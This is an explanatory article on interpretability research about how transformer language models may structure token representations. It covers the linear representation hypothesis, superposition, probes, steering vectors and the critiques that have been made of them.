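# The linear representation hypothesis and superposition: how language models may structure their token representations

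## What are token representations, and where did the two hypotheses come from?

A large language model predicts text. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers that it revises layer by layer until it makes a prediction. Two hypotheses describe how these lists may be organised. According to the linear representation hypothesis, properties of the text correspond to directions in the space of possible lists, and each list is a weighted sum of such directions. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer represents more properties than it has numbers per token, which is possible because only a few of the properties are present at any one token. Developers don't choose how the lists are organised. The organisation develops during training, and researchers have to work it out afterwards.

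### From token to vector and back

Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe its steps in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. A transformer has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and a table, the embedding matrix, with one row of $d$ numbers per token. The model first looks up the row for each input token, and that row is the token's starting vector. Some models also add a vector that encodes the token's position in the text, and *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) includes this vector in its description of the starting point.

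At this stage the word "bank" has the same row in a sentence about rivers as in a sentence about loans. The layers change that. Each layer has two parts. The attention block takes the vectors of the current token and the tokens before it, mixes them with weights that depend on the vectors themselves, and adds the result to the current token's vector. The feed-forward block then works on that one vector alone: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the output. If $x^{l}$ is a token's vector after layer $l$, then

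$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l-1} + \text{Attention}(\ldots), \qquad x^{l} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{FeedForward}(x^{\text{mid}}).$$

(Both formulas leave out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which current models apply before each block.)

Each block adds to the vector instead of overwriting it, so at any depth the vector equals the starting vector plus everything the blocks have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and builds its analysis around it. Blocks "read" from the stream by applying a linear map to it and "write" to it by adding. Whatever one block adds stays in the stream unless a later block adds its negative.

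For example, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and $d = 4096$, so it adds to each token's vector 64 times. In small models $d$ may be a few hundred, and in large ones it can reach the tens of thousands.

After the last layer, the model applies the unembedding, a matrix with one column of $d$ numbers for each token in the vocabulary. It computes the inner product of the last input token's final vector with each column, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Each inner product is a score, or logit, for one candidate next token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable.

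Apart from that same rescaling, the logits are a linear function of a sum, so each block contributes to them separately. A block that adds a vector pointing the same way as the column for "Paris" raises the logit of "Paris". Researchers can also apply the unembedding to earlier layers. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) treats the vector at any layer as if it were the final one and identifies the vocabulary items it matches.

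That vector has several names, including hidden state, activation, embedding and residual stream state. "Token representation" covers all of these and means the vector of $d$ numbers that a model holds for one token at one layer.

### Features, directions and the tools for finding them

A feature is a property of the input that the representation may encode, such as whether the text is in French. The term is hard to define, and in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) discussed three working definitions but were reluctant to commit to any.

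A direction is a vector with its length ignored. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives a candidate for a gender direction. A subspace is the set of all points you can reach by adding multiples of a few directions; two directions give a plane through the origin. Each of the attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, works in a subspace of the residual stream, often one with 64 or 128 dimensions. A sparse sum is a weighted sum of a long list of directions in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that perhaps only five directions out of ten thousand contribute.

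There is no reason to expect each feature to have one of the residual stream's $d$ numbers to itself. Elhage and colleagues (2021) point out that if one rotated the whole space and adjusted every matrix that touches it to match, the numbers would be completely different but the model would behave exactly the same. Inside the feed-forward block, the individual numbers, called neurons, are special because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. But even neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. A neuron that fired on both French text and baseball scores would be an example. Elhage and colleagues (2022) wrote that neurons matching one clean feature seem to be rare in large language models.

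Researchers therefore need other ways to look for features. One is to train a probe, a simple and usually linear model that predicts a feature from the representations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which linear probes recovered the state of an Othello board from a small model trained only on sequences of moves. A successful probe does not show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Researchers can test this more directly by steering, which means changing the representation along a direction and observing the output. In the best-known case, Anthropic researchers increased a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model wrote more about the bridge.

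### One token under both hypotheses

Take the token "Paris" in the sentence "Le train part de Paris". If the linear representation hypothesis is right, its representation at some middle layer might look like this (the features and the numbers are invented):

$$x \approx 3.0\,v_{\text{French}} + 2.1\,v_{\text{city}} + 1.4\,v_{\text{rail}} + 0.8\,v_{\text{after preposition}}$$

Each $v$ is a feature direction of length 1, and its weight is the feature's value on this token. If the four directions are perpendicular, the inner product of $x$ with $v_{\text{French}}$ is exactly 3.0, because the other three terms contribute nothing.

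Now add the superposition hypothesis. Suppose that the layer has 4,096 dimensions and represents 50,000 features. At most 4,096 directions can be mutually perpendicular, so many of the 50,000 must overlap a little. Say that the inner products of $v_{\text{French}}$ with the other three directions are 0.05, −0.02 and 0.03. Reading off "French" then gives

$$3.0 + 2.1(0.05) + 1.4(-0.02) + 0.8(0.03) = 3.101.$$

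The surplus of 0.101 is interference, which also affects the readings of absent features. If the direction for "this is a recipe" overlaps with $v_{\text{French}}$ by 0.04 and with nothing else in the sum, it gives a reading of 0.12 even though the sentence isn't about food. Errors of this size are tolerable, and a nonlinear function can set small readings to zero. But if a thousand features were active on the token instead of four, the errors could add up and make the readings useless, which is why the hypothesis depends on sparsity.

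### Word vectors and the analogy tests

The idea that directions in a vector space carry meaning is older than the transformer. Work on representing words as vectors goes back at least to 1986, but the finding that drew attention to directions came from Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), then at Microsoft Research, in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*. They took the word vectors from a recurrent network, an earlier kind of language model, which had learned to predict the next word in 320 million words of broadcast news. Pairs of words in the same relation turned out to differ by roughly the same vector. The step from "apple" to "apples" was close to the step from "car" to "cars", and "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landed very near "queen". Rearranged, the second example reads

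$$x_{\text{queen}} - x_{\text{king}} \approx x_{\text{woman}} - x_{\text{man}},$$

so one and the same vector turns a male word into its female counterpart, whichever word one starts from. That is what a feature direction would look like.

Two more papers from 2013 spread the result. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* introduced faster ways to learn word vectors and repeated the king and queen example. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* reported that "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" is closer to "Paris" than to any other word.

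The method was less accurate on average than the examples suggest. Mikolov and colleagues wrote 8,000 questions of the form "good is to better as rough is to what?", computed the point where the answer should lie, and took the word whose vector had the smallest angle to it. Their best vectors, with 1,600 numbers each, gave the right word 39.6% of the time. Guessing would have been right in a small fraction of a percent of cases, so the vectors did capture some of these relationships, but accuracy was uneven, at 62.2% on verb forms and 23.9% on adjectives.

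Later vectors did better on the standard analogy tests, but early results suggested that this might not be steady progress. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, reportedly scored 75% on one analogy test but below 30% on a broader one, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) built BATS for *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*. They trained GloVe themselves on about 5 billion words and ran the same model on both tests. It scored 80.4% on the older Google test and 28.5% on BATS.

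The two tests cover different mixes of relations. More than half of the semantic questions in the Google test concern the relation between a country and its capital. BATS has 99,200 questions spread over 40 relations, with equal shares for inflection (student, students), word formation (able, unable), dictionary relations such as synonyms, and encyclopedic facts. Gladkova and colleagues give detailed figures for a second kind of word vector, built from counts of which words occur together, and its accuracy varied widely between relations. Capitals reached 79% at the best setting and regular plurals 71%. Pairs like "life" and "lifeless" scored zero, as did animals and their shelters. The male–female relation, which made the idea famous, reached at most 25%.

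A low score does not prove that a relation has no direction. The vectors may not capture the relation, or they may capture it in a form that subtraction cannot retrieve, and Gladkova and colleagues left both possibilities open. The test is also lenient in one way, because the search skips the three words in the question, so "king" can never be returned as the answer to a question that contains it. The BATS result does show that a few striking examples are not enough to establish linear structure in general. These vectors are also fixed, one per word, so they correspond to the first lookup in a transformer, before any layer has added anything.

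### Two hypotheses in one paper

The second idea, the sparse sum, appeared in the same field. Arora, Li and colleagues argued in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016) that the vector for an ambiguous word like "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for each of its senses. They used sparse coding to recover those senses from a shared list of about 2,000 directions.

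Transformers are under pressure to do something similar, partly because a feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues (2021) calculated that halfway through a 50-layer model, there are 100 times as many neurons in earlier layers as the stream has dimensions, and the stream must carry their output to just as many neurons in later layers. They suggested that the neurons communicate "in superposition", but did not develop the idea further.

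The following year, *Toy Models of Superposition*, by an overlapping group of Anthropic researchers, discussed the two claims together. Elhage and colleagues (2022) called a representation linear if its features correspond to directions, wrote the representation as a weighted sum of those directions, and defined superposition as having more features than dimensions. They did not present superposition as a new idea, since earlier interpretability papers had considered it and it has close relatives in neuroscience and in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. They added a demonstration in small networks with artificial data, but cautioned that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

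The term "linear representation hypothesis" caught on quickly. Lee and colleagues searched Google Scholar in December 2025 for papers that explicitly use it. They found three from before 2022, all of which used it in other contexts; the oldest, from 1976, is about whether people picture numbers along a line. The number of new papers then rose from 2 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

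This growth is a poor measure of how much evidence has accumulated. Lee and colleagues sorted the papers in their survey by what each one does with the hypothesis. By far the largest group, nearly forty papers, used it to justify a linear tool such as a probe or a steering vector. Eleven reported supporting examples, six reported counterexamples and two ran a formal statistical test, with some papers in more than one group. Many papers therefore assume the hypothesis without testing it. If it fails for a particular model, layer and feature, the measurements in those papers still stand, but the reason for using a linear tool there is weaker, and a nonlinear one might have found more.

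## What does the linear representation hypothesis claim?

Researchers use "linear representation hypothesis" for several different claims. Some are about how a model builds a vector, and others are about what one can read from the vector or change by editing it. One of these claims can be true of a model while another is false, so evidence for one does not automatically support the rest.

### Features as directions that add

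Most later versions respond to the one in *Toy Models of Superposition*. There, Elhage and colleagues (2022) split the idea into two properties. Decomposability means that one can describe a representation in terms of features that make sense independently of each other. Linearity means that the representation is a weighted sum of feature directions, as in the "Paris" example. With directions $W_{f_i}$ and feature values $x_{f_i}$, it is

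$$x_{f_1}W_{f_1} + x_{f_2}W_{f_2} + \ldots$$

"Linear" describes only the step from feature values to the vector. The step from the text to the feature values is almost certainly nonlinear, as Elhage and colleagues stress. For example, a model can't detect sarcasm by adding up a score for each word, because "great" is praise in one sentence and a complaint in another. It may need many layers of nonlinear computation. The hypothesis claims only that the model stores the result as some multiple of one fixed vector.

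The claim also depends on what counts as a feature, and none of the three definitions that Elhage and colleagues considered is fully satisfactory. If any function of the input is a feature, then so is an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car". If only properties that people understand are features, the definition excludes useful properties that a model has discovered and people have not. Elhage and colleagues wrote their paper with a third definition in mind, which they admitted is slightly circular. It says that a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to.

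Whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a feature. Suppose a layer stores a number $z$ as the vector $(z, z^2)$. If the number is the feature, the representation is not linear, because the vector moves along a curve as $z$ grows. But if $z$ and $z^2$ are two separate features, the same vector is $z(1,0) + z^2(0,1)$, which is linear. Elhage and colleagues conceded that nonlinear representations can be redescribed as linear ones "with more exotic features". Unless researchers decide beforehand what the features are, they can reconcile the claim with almost any result.

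In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, wrote that the 2022 definition had conflated the claim that every feature is one-dimensional with the claim that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He divided the second claim into "Composition as Addition", meaning that the vectors of features that occur together add, and "Intensity as Scaling", meaning that a more intense feature has a longer vector in the same direction. Olah thought mathematical linearity mattered far more than one-dimensionality. Most interpretability methods can adapt with little change if some features need several dimensions, but researchers have to rethink much of what they do if vectors don't add and scale.

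On this reading, a feature may occupy a plane. The days of the week could each have their own direction in a shared plane, so that turning the vector changes the day and lengthening it makes the day more prominent. The definition rules out, for example, making Monday a short vector and Tuesday a longer one in the same direction, because length already represents intensity. Olah allowed for a constant offset, so the zero point need not be the origin. He also considered requiring that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity up to some noise, but he wasn't sure that this belonged in the definition, or that any of his definitions would last.

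Lee and colleagues credit Lewis Smith with separating a strong and a weak version of the hypothesis in 2024. In the strong version, all the features that neural networks use correspond to linear directions, while in the weak version some of them do. One clear counterexample is enough to refute the strong version, and Lee and colleagues count the circular arrangement of weekdays in some models as one. It is a counterexample only if features have to be one-dimensional, because under Olah's definition a circle in a plane can still be a linear representation.

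### Word pairs and the causal inner product

The most detailed mathematical version comes from Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. Veitch recalled in a talk, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, that he had wanted to know whether the hypothesis was true but soon switched to asking what it meant. In Park and colleagues' slides, "linear" has three meanings:

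- **Subspace:** pairs of words that differ in one concept differ by parallel vectors, so "woman" minus "man" points the same way as "queen" minus "king".
- **Measurement:** a linear probe can measure the concept, for example whether a text is in French or English.
- **Intervention:** adding a fixed vector to the representation of "He is the" changes the likely next word from "king" to "queen".

It isn't obvious that these go together. To connect them, Park and colleagues used the unembedding step. Write $\lambda(x)$ for the final vector of the context $x$ and $\gamma(y)$ for the unembedding vector of the token $y$. The probability of $y$ is proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x)^\top\gamma(y))$. Now take a counterfactual pair, meaning two words that differ only in the concept of interest, such as "king" and "queen". In the ratio of their probabilities, the sum that softmax divides by cancels out,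 and what remains, in the derivation that Lee and colleagues set out, is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)} = \lambda(x)^\top\big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big).$$

The difference between the two unembedding vectors is therefore a linear probe that measures how strongly the context favours "queen" over "king". If the differences for "man" and "woman", "actor" and "actress" and so on are parallel to it, a single vector $\bar\gamma$ measures gender for all these pairs. The subspace claim thus leads to the measurement claim. The equation holds for any model with a softmax output, even an untrained one, so it is not evidence for either claim. Park and colleagues had to show by experiment that different pairs share a direction.

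Intervention is harder because the added vector should change the target concept without changing others. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if each can vary while the other stays fixed. Gender and language are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. If the vectors for gender and language overlap, adding the gender vector to a context also makes French words more or less likely.

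Whether two vectors overlap depends on the coordinates, however, and the model's behaviour does not fix these. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates the point as a change of coordinates. One can multiply every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix $A$ and every context vector by $A^{-\top}$, the inverse of its transpose, and all the probabilities stay the same. The angles between the unembedding vectors do not. With

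$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

the perpendicular vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ become $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, which are 45 degrees apart.

Park and colleagues therefore looked for an inner product under which causally separable concepts are perpendicular, and called it the causal inner product. Their poster gives this estimate of it:

$$\langle\bar\gamma,\bar\gamma'\rangle_C = \bar\gamma^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\bar\gamma'.$$

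$\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$, the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, describes how widely they spread along each direction and which directions vary together. Its inverse gives less weight to directions with a wide spread. According to the forum explainer *The Causal Inner Product*, this choice assumes that concepts that can vary separately are also statistically independent, and that low covariance is a sign of independence.

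The same matrix turns the vector that measures a concept, $\bar\gamma$, into the vector that changes it, $\bar\lambda = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma$. As an invented example in two dimensions, suppose the vocabulary has variance 4 along one axis and 1 along the other, with no covariance, and the measuring vectors are $(2,1)$ for gender and $(2,-1)$ for language. Their ordinary inner product is $4 - 1 = 3$, but their causal inner product is $4/4 - 1/1 = 0$. The steering vector for gender is $(2/4, 1/1) = (0.5, 1)$. Adding it to a context raises the log-odds of the female word by $0.5\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 1 = 2$ and changes the log-odds of French by $0.5\cdot 2 - 1\cdot 1 = 0$. Adding the measuring vector $(2,1)$ instead would raise the two log-odds by 5 and 3.

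Park and colleagues tested the theory on LLaMA-2 7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, using word pairs from an analogy dataset. According to their poster, the differences within counterfactual pairs were more parallel to the concept's vector than the differences within random pairs. In the summary by Lee and colleagues, the result held for gender, translation, plurals, other changes of word form, and countries and their capitals, but not for wholes and their parts. Causally separable concepts were perpendicular under the causal inner product, and adding a steering vector changed the intended concept in the output without changing the concepts causally separable from it.

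The method needs a concept with two values and a pair of single tokens that differ in that concept. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that truthfulness has no such pair, and that one pair can match several concepts. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but they are also different chess pieces. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to features without a natural opposite, such as whether the output is about an animal.

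### One layer, and the problem of chance

The formula with $\lambda(x)^\top\gamma(y)$ describes only the vector that the model passes to the unembedding. As Lee and colleagues note, Park and colleagues' guarantees therefore hold only for the final layer, so they don't cover a probe in layer 15. Yet most experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Some of the algebra does carry over to any layer. If a feature's reading is the inner product of the representation with $v$, then adding $\alpha v$ raises the reading by $\alpha\lVert v\rVert^2$. But this is true of any vector in any space, so it doesn't show whether the later layers will respond to the change.

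*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, mainly objects that perpendicular directions show up practically everywhere, even where the theory gives no reason to expect them. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two of them is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA-2 7B. The causal inner product strengthens the effect because it is equivalent to whitening the space, which means rescaling it until the vocabulary spreads equally in every direction. Lee and colleagues cite the critique for the finding that whitening can make random vectors nearly perpendicular even when the concepts are not causally separable.

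The 2025 paper included a sharper test for nested concepts, in which the vector from "animal" to "mammal" should be perpendicular to the vector for "animal". It nearly was, and replacing "animal" with a random vector $r$ gave a very different result. Lee and colleagues reply that this comparison does little to rule out chance, because its outcome was almost guaranteed. If $m$ is the vector for "mammal", then $(m - r)^\top r = m^\top r - \lVert r\rVert^2$, and since $m^\top r$ is close to zero, the product is close to $-\lVert r\rVert^2$.

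These objections seriously weaken the evidence based on right angles. They weaken the finding that counterfactual pairs are more parallel than random ones much less, because random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular and almost never parallel. That finding, the one closest to the old word analogies, is therefore the best support for a linear representation in LLaMA-2.

### Storing a feature and reading it back

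Park and colleagues have one vector for measuring a concept and another for changing it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, draw a related distinction that applies to any layer. They treat a feature as a function that assigns a number $z_i$ to each text, whether or not any model computes it. Linear representation means that the model's vector is

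$$x = z_1a_1 + z_2a_2 + \ldots + z_ma_m,$$

where $a_i$ is the representation vector of feature $i$. Linear accessibility means that each feature has a probe vector $b_i$ whose inner product with $x$ equals $z_i$ to within some error $\epsilon$. Elhage and colleagues had treated accessibility as a benefit that comes with linear representation, since a neuron in the next layer could pick out the feature in one step.

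Garg and colleagues illustrate the difference with two features, "cat" and "happy". Let their representation vectors be $a_{\text{cat}} = (1, 0)$ and $a_{\text{happy}} = (0.6, 0.8)$, which are far from perpendicular. A text with a cat value of 2 and a happy value of 1 then has the representation

$$2(1, 0) + 1(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).$$

Using the representation vectors themselves as probes gives 2.6 for "cat" and 2.2 for "happy", which are both wrong. The right probes are $b_{\text{cat}} = (1, -0.75)$ and $b_{\text{happy}} = (0, 1.25)$:

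$$2.6\cdot 1 - 0.8\cdot 0.75 = 2, \qquad 2.6\cdot 0 + 0.8\cdot 1.25 = 1.$$

The probes work because each one is perpendicular to the other feature's representation vector ($b_{\text{cat}} \perp a_{\text{happy}}$ and $b_{\text{happy}} \perp a_{\text{cat}}$). The two representation vectors don't have to be perpendicular to each other.

For the same reason, a good probe can be a bad steering vector. Adding $a_{\text{cat}}$ raises "cat" by 1 and leaves happiness unchanged, giving $(3.6, 0.8)$ and readings of 3 and 1. Adding $b_{\text{cat}}$ instead gives $(3.6, 0.05)$ and readings of about 3.56 and 0.06, so "cat" rises by more than 1 and nearly all the happiness is lost.

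Garg and colleagues show that the two kinds of vector can differ far more than this. In their construction, the vectors $c_1, c_2, \ldots$, $a^*$ and $b^*$ are all nearly perpendicular to one another, and $a_i = c_i + 3a^*$ and $b_i = c_i + 3b^*$. All the representation vectors then point in almost the same direction, with cosines of about 0.9, and so do all the probes, but a feature's own two vectors have a cosine of only about 0.1. The probes still work because $a^*$ and $b^*$ are nearly perpendicular, so these shared parts add almost nothing to the inner product of a probe and a representation vector. The vectors in this example are about 3.2 times as long as the $c_i$. Garg and colleagues prove that if every vector instead has a length close to 1 and the errors are small, each feature's two vectors nearly coincide and different features are nearly perpendicular. They also apply the distinction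 to sparse autoencoders, which learn one set of weights for reading features and another for writing them. Researchers have wondered which set contains the "true" directions. Neither set has to be the only true one, because a feature can have both a probe vector and a different representation vector.

A feature can be linearly represented without being linearly accessible. Add a third feature, "question", to the example, with the representation vector $(0, 1)$. Its probe would have to be perpendicular to both $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, but the only such vector in the plane is the zero vector. The representation is still a weighted sum, but no linear probe can isolate "question". A nonlinear method may still isolate it if we assume that few features are active. The vector $(0.6, 0.8)$ could mean "happy" at 1, or "cat" at 0.6 together with "question" at 0.8, and the first explanation is sparser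 because it uses only one feature. Garg and colleagues prove that, in general, a layer needs more dimensions if every feature must be readable by a linear probe than if nonlinear methods are allowed.

The reverse implication also fails. In the earlier example with $(z, z^2)$, the probe $(1, 0)$ recovers $z$ perfectly, although the vector is not a fixed direction scaled by $z$. A successful linear probe therefore shows that a feature is accessible, but not that the model represents it as a single direction or that adding the probe vector would change that feature alone.

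### What would count against the hypothesis?

Most papers that invoke the hypothesis rely on its weak version, which Lee and colleagues argue nobody can refute. The weak version covers only "some" features, so if a feature turns out to have a nonlinear representation, a defender can answer that it wasn't one of them. Supporting examples don't establish a general law either, because a direction for one feature is no evidence about the next, and two studies may use the same word for different things. Park and colleagues use "gender" for the step from "king" to "queen", while Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet looked at gender bias in sentences about nurses. A result about one language model also may not hold for its successor.

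Formal statistical tests have not solved the problem. According to Lee and colleagues, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that embeddings line up with attributes such as gender, age and occupation better than they do when the labels are randomly shuffled. This is evidence that the match is better than chance, but it falls far short of showing that linear directions organise the space.

Lee and colleagues propose to replace the general hypothesis with many specific ones. A claim must name the model, the place in the model where one takes the representation, the feature, and the data. The choice of feature alone can decide the result. In the Othello model, linear probes do much better at "my piece or yours" than at "black or white". Once these things are fixed, the feature has a linear representation if some matrix $W$ and offset $b$ satisfy

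$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\ell_f\big(W\,\mathrm{emb}(x) + b,\; y_f(x)\big)\Big] \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $\mathrm{emb}(x)$ is the representation of the text $x$, $y_f(x)$ is the true value of the feature, $\ell_f$ is a penalty for wrong answers, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest average penalty over the data $\mathcal{D}$ that the researcher will accept. An example of such a claim, which could turn out to be false, is "a linear probe at layer 15 of this model identifies the language of Wikipedia sentences with less than 2% error".

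The formula covers only whether the information is present in a linearly readable form. Lee and colleagues treat the claim that the model uses this information as separate. To test that claim, researchers edit the representation as if the feature had a different value and check whether the output changes accordingly. If they edit "French" to "German" and the model keeps writing French, the model may hold the information at that point without using it.

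This is an improvement, but the definition still leaves much to the researcher's judgment. If a feature is absent from 99% of the texts, a probe that always predicts "absent" has an error of only 1%, so $\varepsilon$ has to be well below that. In Garg and colleagues' terms, the formula also tests linear accessibility rather than linear representation, so the vector $(z, z^2)$ would pass. A collection of specific findings also doesn't explain why some features are linear and others aren't, which Lee and colleagues list as an open problem.

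### Which representations count as the same?

A claim can be ambiguous even if it specifies the model, layer, feature and data. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the versions of the hypothesis differ in which representations they treat as equivalent. Some changes to a model's vectors only redescribe the representation, much as converting miles to kilometres redescribes a distance, and a claim about the representation should still hold after them. The "group action" in the title is the mathematical term for a specified family of such changes.

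Suppose we replace every representation $h$ with $Ah + t$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix and $t$ is a fixed shift. The object that stands for the feature must also change, and how it changes depends on the version of the hypothesis.

| Version | What stands for the feature | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | a difference $v$ between two representations | $Av$ |
| Decoding | a probe $w$ | $A^{-\top}w$ |
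| Superposition | a direction $W_i$ in a weighted sum | $AW_i$ |
| Subspace | a flat piece $U$ with several dimensions | $AU$ |

The probe follows a different rule from the others. A probe and a steering vector are both lists of $d$ numbers, so researchers often compare them or use one as the other. Yao and colleagues show that there is no general way to convert a probe into a displacement without first choosing an inner product. Many researchers make this choice without mentioning it, though Park and colleagues made it explicitly.

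Claims about angles and lengths need further assumptions. A general matrix $A$ changes both. Rotating the space and scaling it uniformly preserves angles but changes lengths, and only rotations, reflections and shifts preserve both. So saying that two features are perpendicular requires more assumptions than saying that each has a direction, and saying how strongly to steer requires still more. Yao and colleagues illustrate this with a well-known study of how models refuse harmful requests, in which Arditi and colleagues (2024) computed one vector and used it in two ways. They added it to representations, where its length matters, and they removed its direction from representations, where its length is irrelevant. Both edits worked, but Yao and colleagues object that Arditi and colleagues present them as evidence for a single "refusal direction" even though the edits depend on different properties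 of the vector.

The architecture sometimes determines which changes to a model's vectors leave its function the same. Attention heads compare a "query" vector from one token with a "key" vector from another by taking their inner product. In the basic design, multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by the inverse of its transpose leaves the model computing exactly the same function. The angle between two keys can change, so it is not a property of that function. This operation doesn't change representations in the residual stream, so it is no argument against measuring angles there.

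Training produces one particular set of weights, and the angles in those weights are real. Yao and colleagues accept this objection, but say the angles are facts about a single training run until someone shows that they recur in other runs. Their argument does not overturn any of the experiments, but it narrows what some of them establish. It also makes the dispute over perpendicular concepts more precise. Park and colleagues and their critics can both be right about the angles they measured, but it is still unsettled which inner product, if any, makes those angles meaningful for the model.

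## What does superposition add, and how do the two claims fit together?

The linear representation hypothesis places no limit on the number of features. A layer with 4,096 dimensions could represent ten features as directions, or 50,000. The superposition hypothesis is a claim about that number, namely that it is larger than the number of dimensions. Together, the two claims give a model of a token representation $h$:

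$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\,w_i + \xi, \qquad m > d, \qquad \text{at most } k \text{ of the } f_i \text{ nonzero.}$$

Here $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$ on this token, $w_i$ is its direction, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and the residual $\xi$ is what the features don't explain. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sum to review how well a network can recover the $f_i$.

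### Which assumption does what?

The weighted sum comes from the linear representation hypothesis, and $m > d$ comes from the superposition hypothesis. The sparsity limit $k$ is a further assumption about the text. Another common assumption is that the directions are nearly perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues included it when they set out the superposition hypothesis, but Garg and colleagues' construction, which uses nearly parallel representation vectors, shows that a layer doesn't need it.

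Sparsity is harder to give up, because without it the equation would hold for practically any vector. If the directions span the whole space, every vector is a weighted sum of them with no residual, and if $m > d$, there are infinitely many such sums. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes sparsity as an empirical observation and as central to the superposition hypothesis.

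Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the problem with colours. They represent red, green and blue by three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

$$w_{\text{red}} = (1, 0), \quad w_{\text{green}} = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad w_{\text{blue}} = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

A dark red with a red value of 1/3 and no green or blue has the vector $(1/3, 0)$. So does a salmon colour with a red value of 1 and green and blue values of 2/3, because equal amounts of the three colours cancel out. If we allow at most two colours at a time, in amounts that can't be negative, only the dark red fits, but the plane can no longer represent salmon or white. The ban on negative amounts matters as much as sparsity, because without it the two-colour combination of $-1/3$ green and $-1/3$ blue would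 also give $(1/3, 0)$.

In *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024) postulate both hypotheses at once but leave out sparsity. They subtract the average unembedding vector from each token's unembedding vector and assume that the result is a weighted sum of vectors for all the concepts the model represents, with far more concepts than dimensions. Almost any vector can be decomposed this way, so it is hard to see what could refute the postulate. It also concerns the fixed vectors of the vocabulary, whereas the joint model describes a token in its context. Valois and colleagues mainly use the postulate to justify a method. They estimate a concept's vector by averaging the vectors of tokens that share the concept, then extend the idea to words of several tokens, which they treat as ordered lists of vectors called frames. This lets them guide a model's output towards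 a chosen concept, which is useful but doesn't show that any token's vector is a sum of just a few concepts.

### From sparse sums to subspaces

Sparsity leads directly to a statement about subspaces. Ignore the residual for now and suppose that the active features on a token are the ones in some set $K$ with $k$ members. Then $h$ is a weighted sum of the $k$ directions in $K$. As the feature values change, $h$ moves around, but it can't leave the subspace that those directions span, which has at most $k$ dimensions. A different token may have a different set of active features and lie in a different subspace. All tokens together therefore lie in

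$$\bigcup_{|K| = k} \operatorname{span}\{w_i : i \in K\},$$

which is a union of up to $\binom{m}{k}$ subspaces. ("Up to", because different sets can span the same subspace. Tokens with fewer than $k$ active features need no extra pieces, since their subspaces lie inside the larger ones.)

In three dimensions, for example, six features can have directions along the six lines that join opposite corners of an icosahedron, the regular solid with 20 triangular faces, with one feature per line. If each token has exactly two active features, there are $\binom{6}{2} = 15$ possible pairs, and each pair spans a plane through the origin. No three of the directions lie in one plane, so the 15 planes are all different, and every token lies on one of them.

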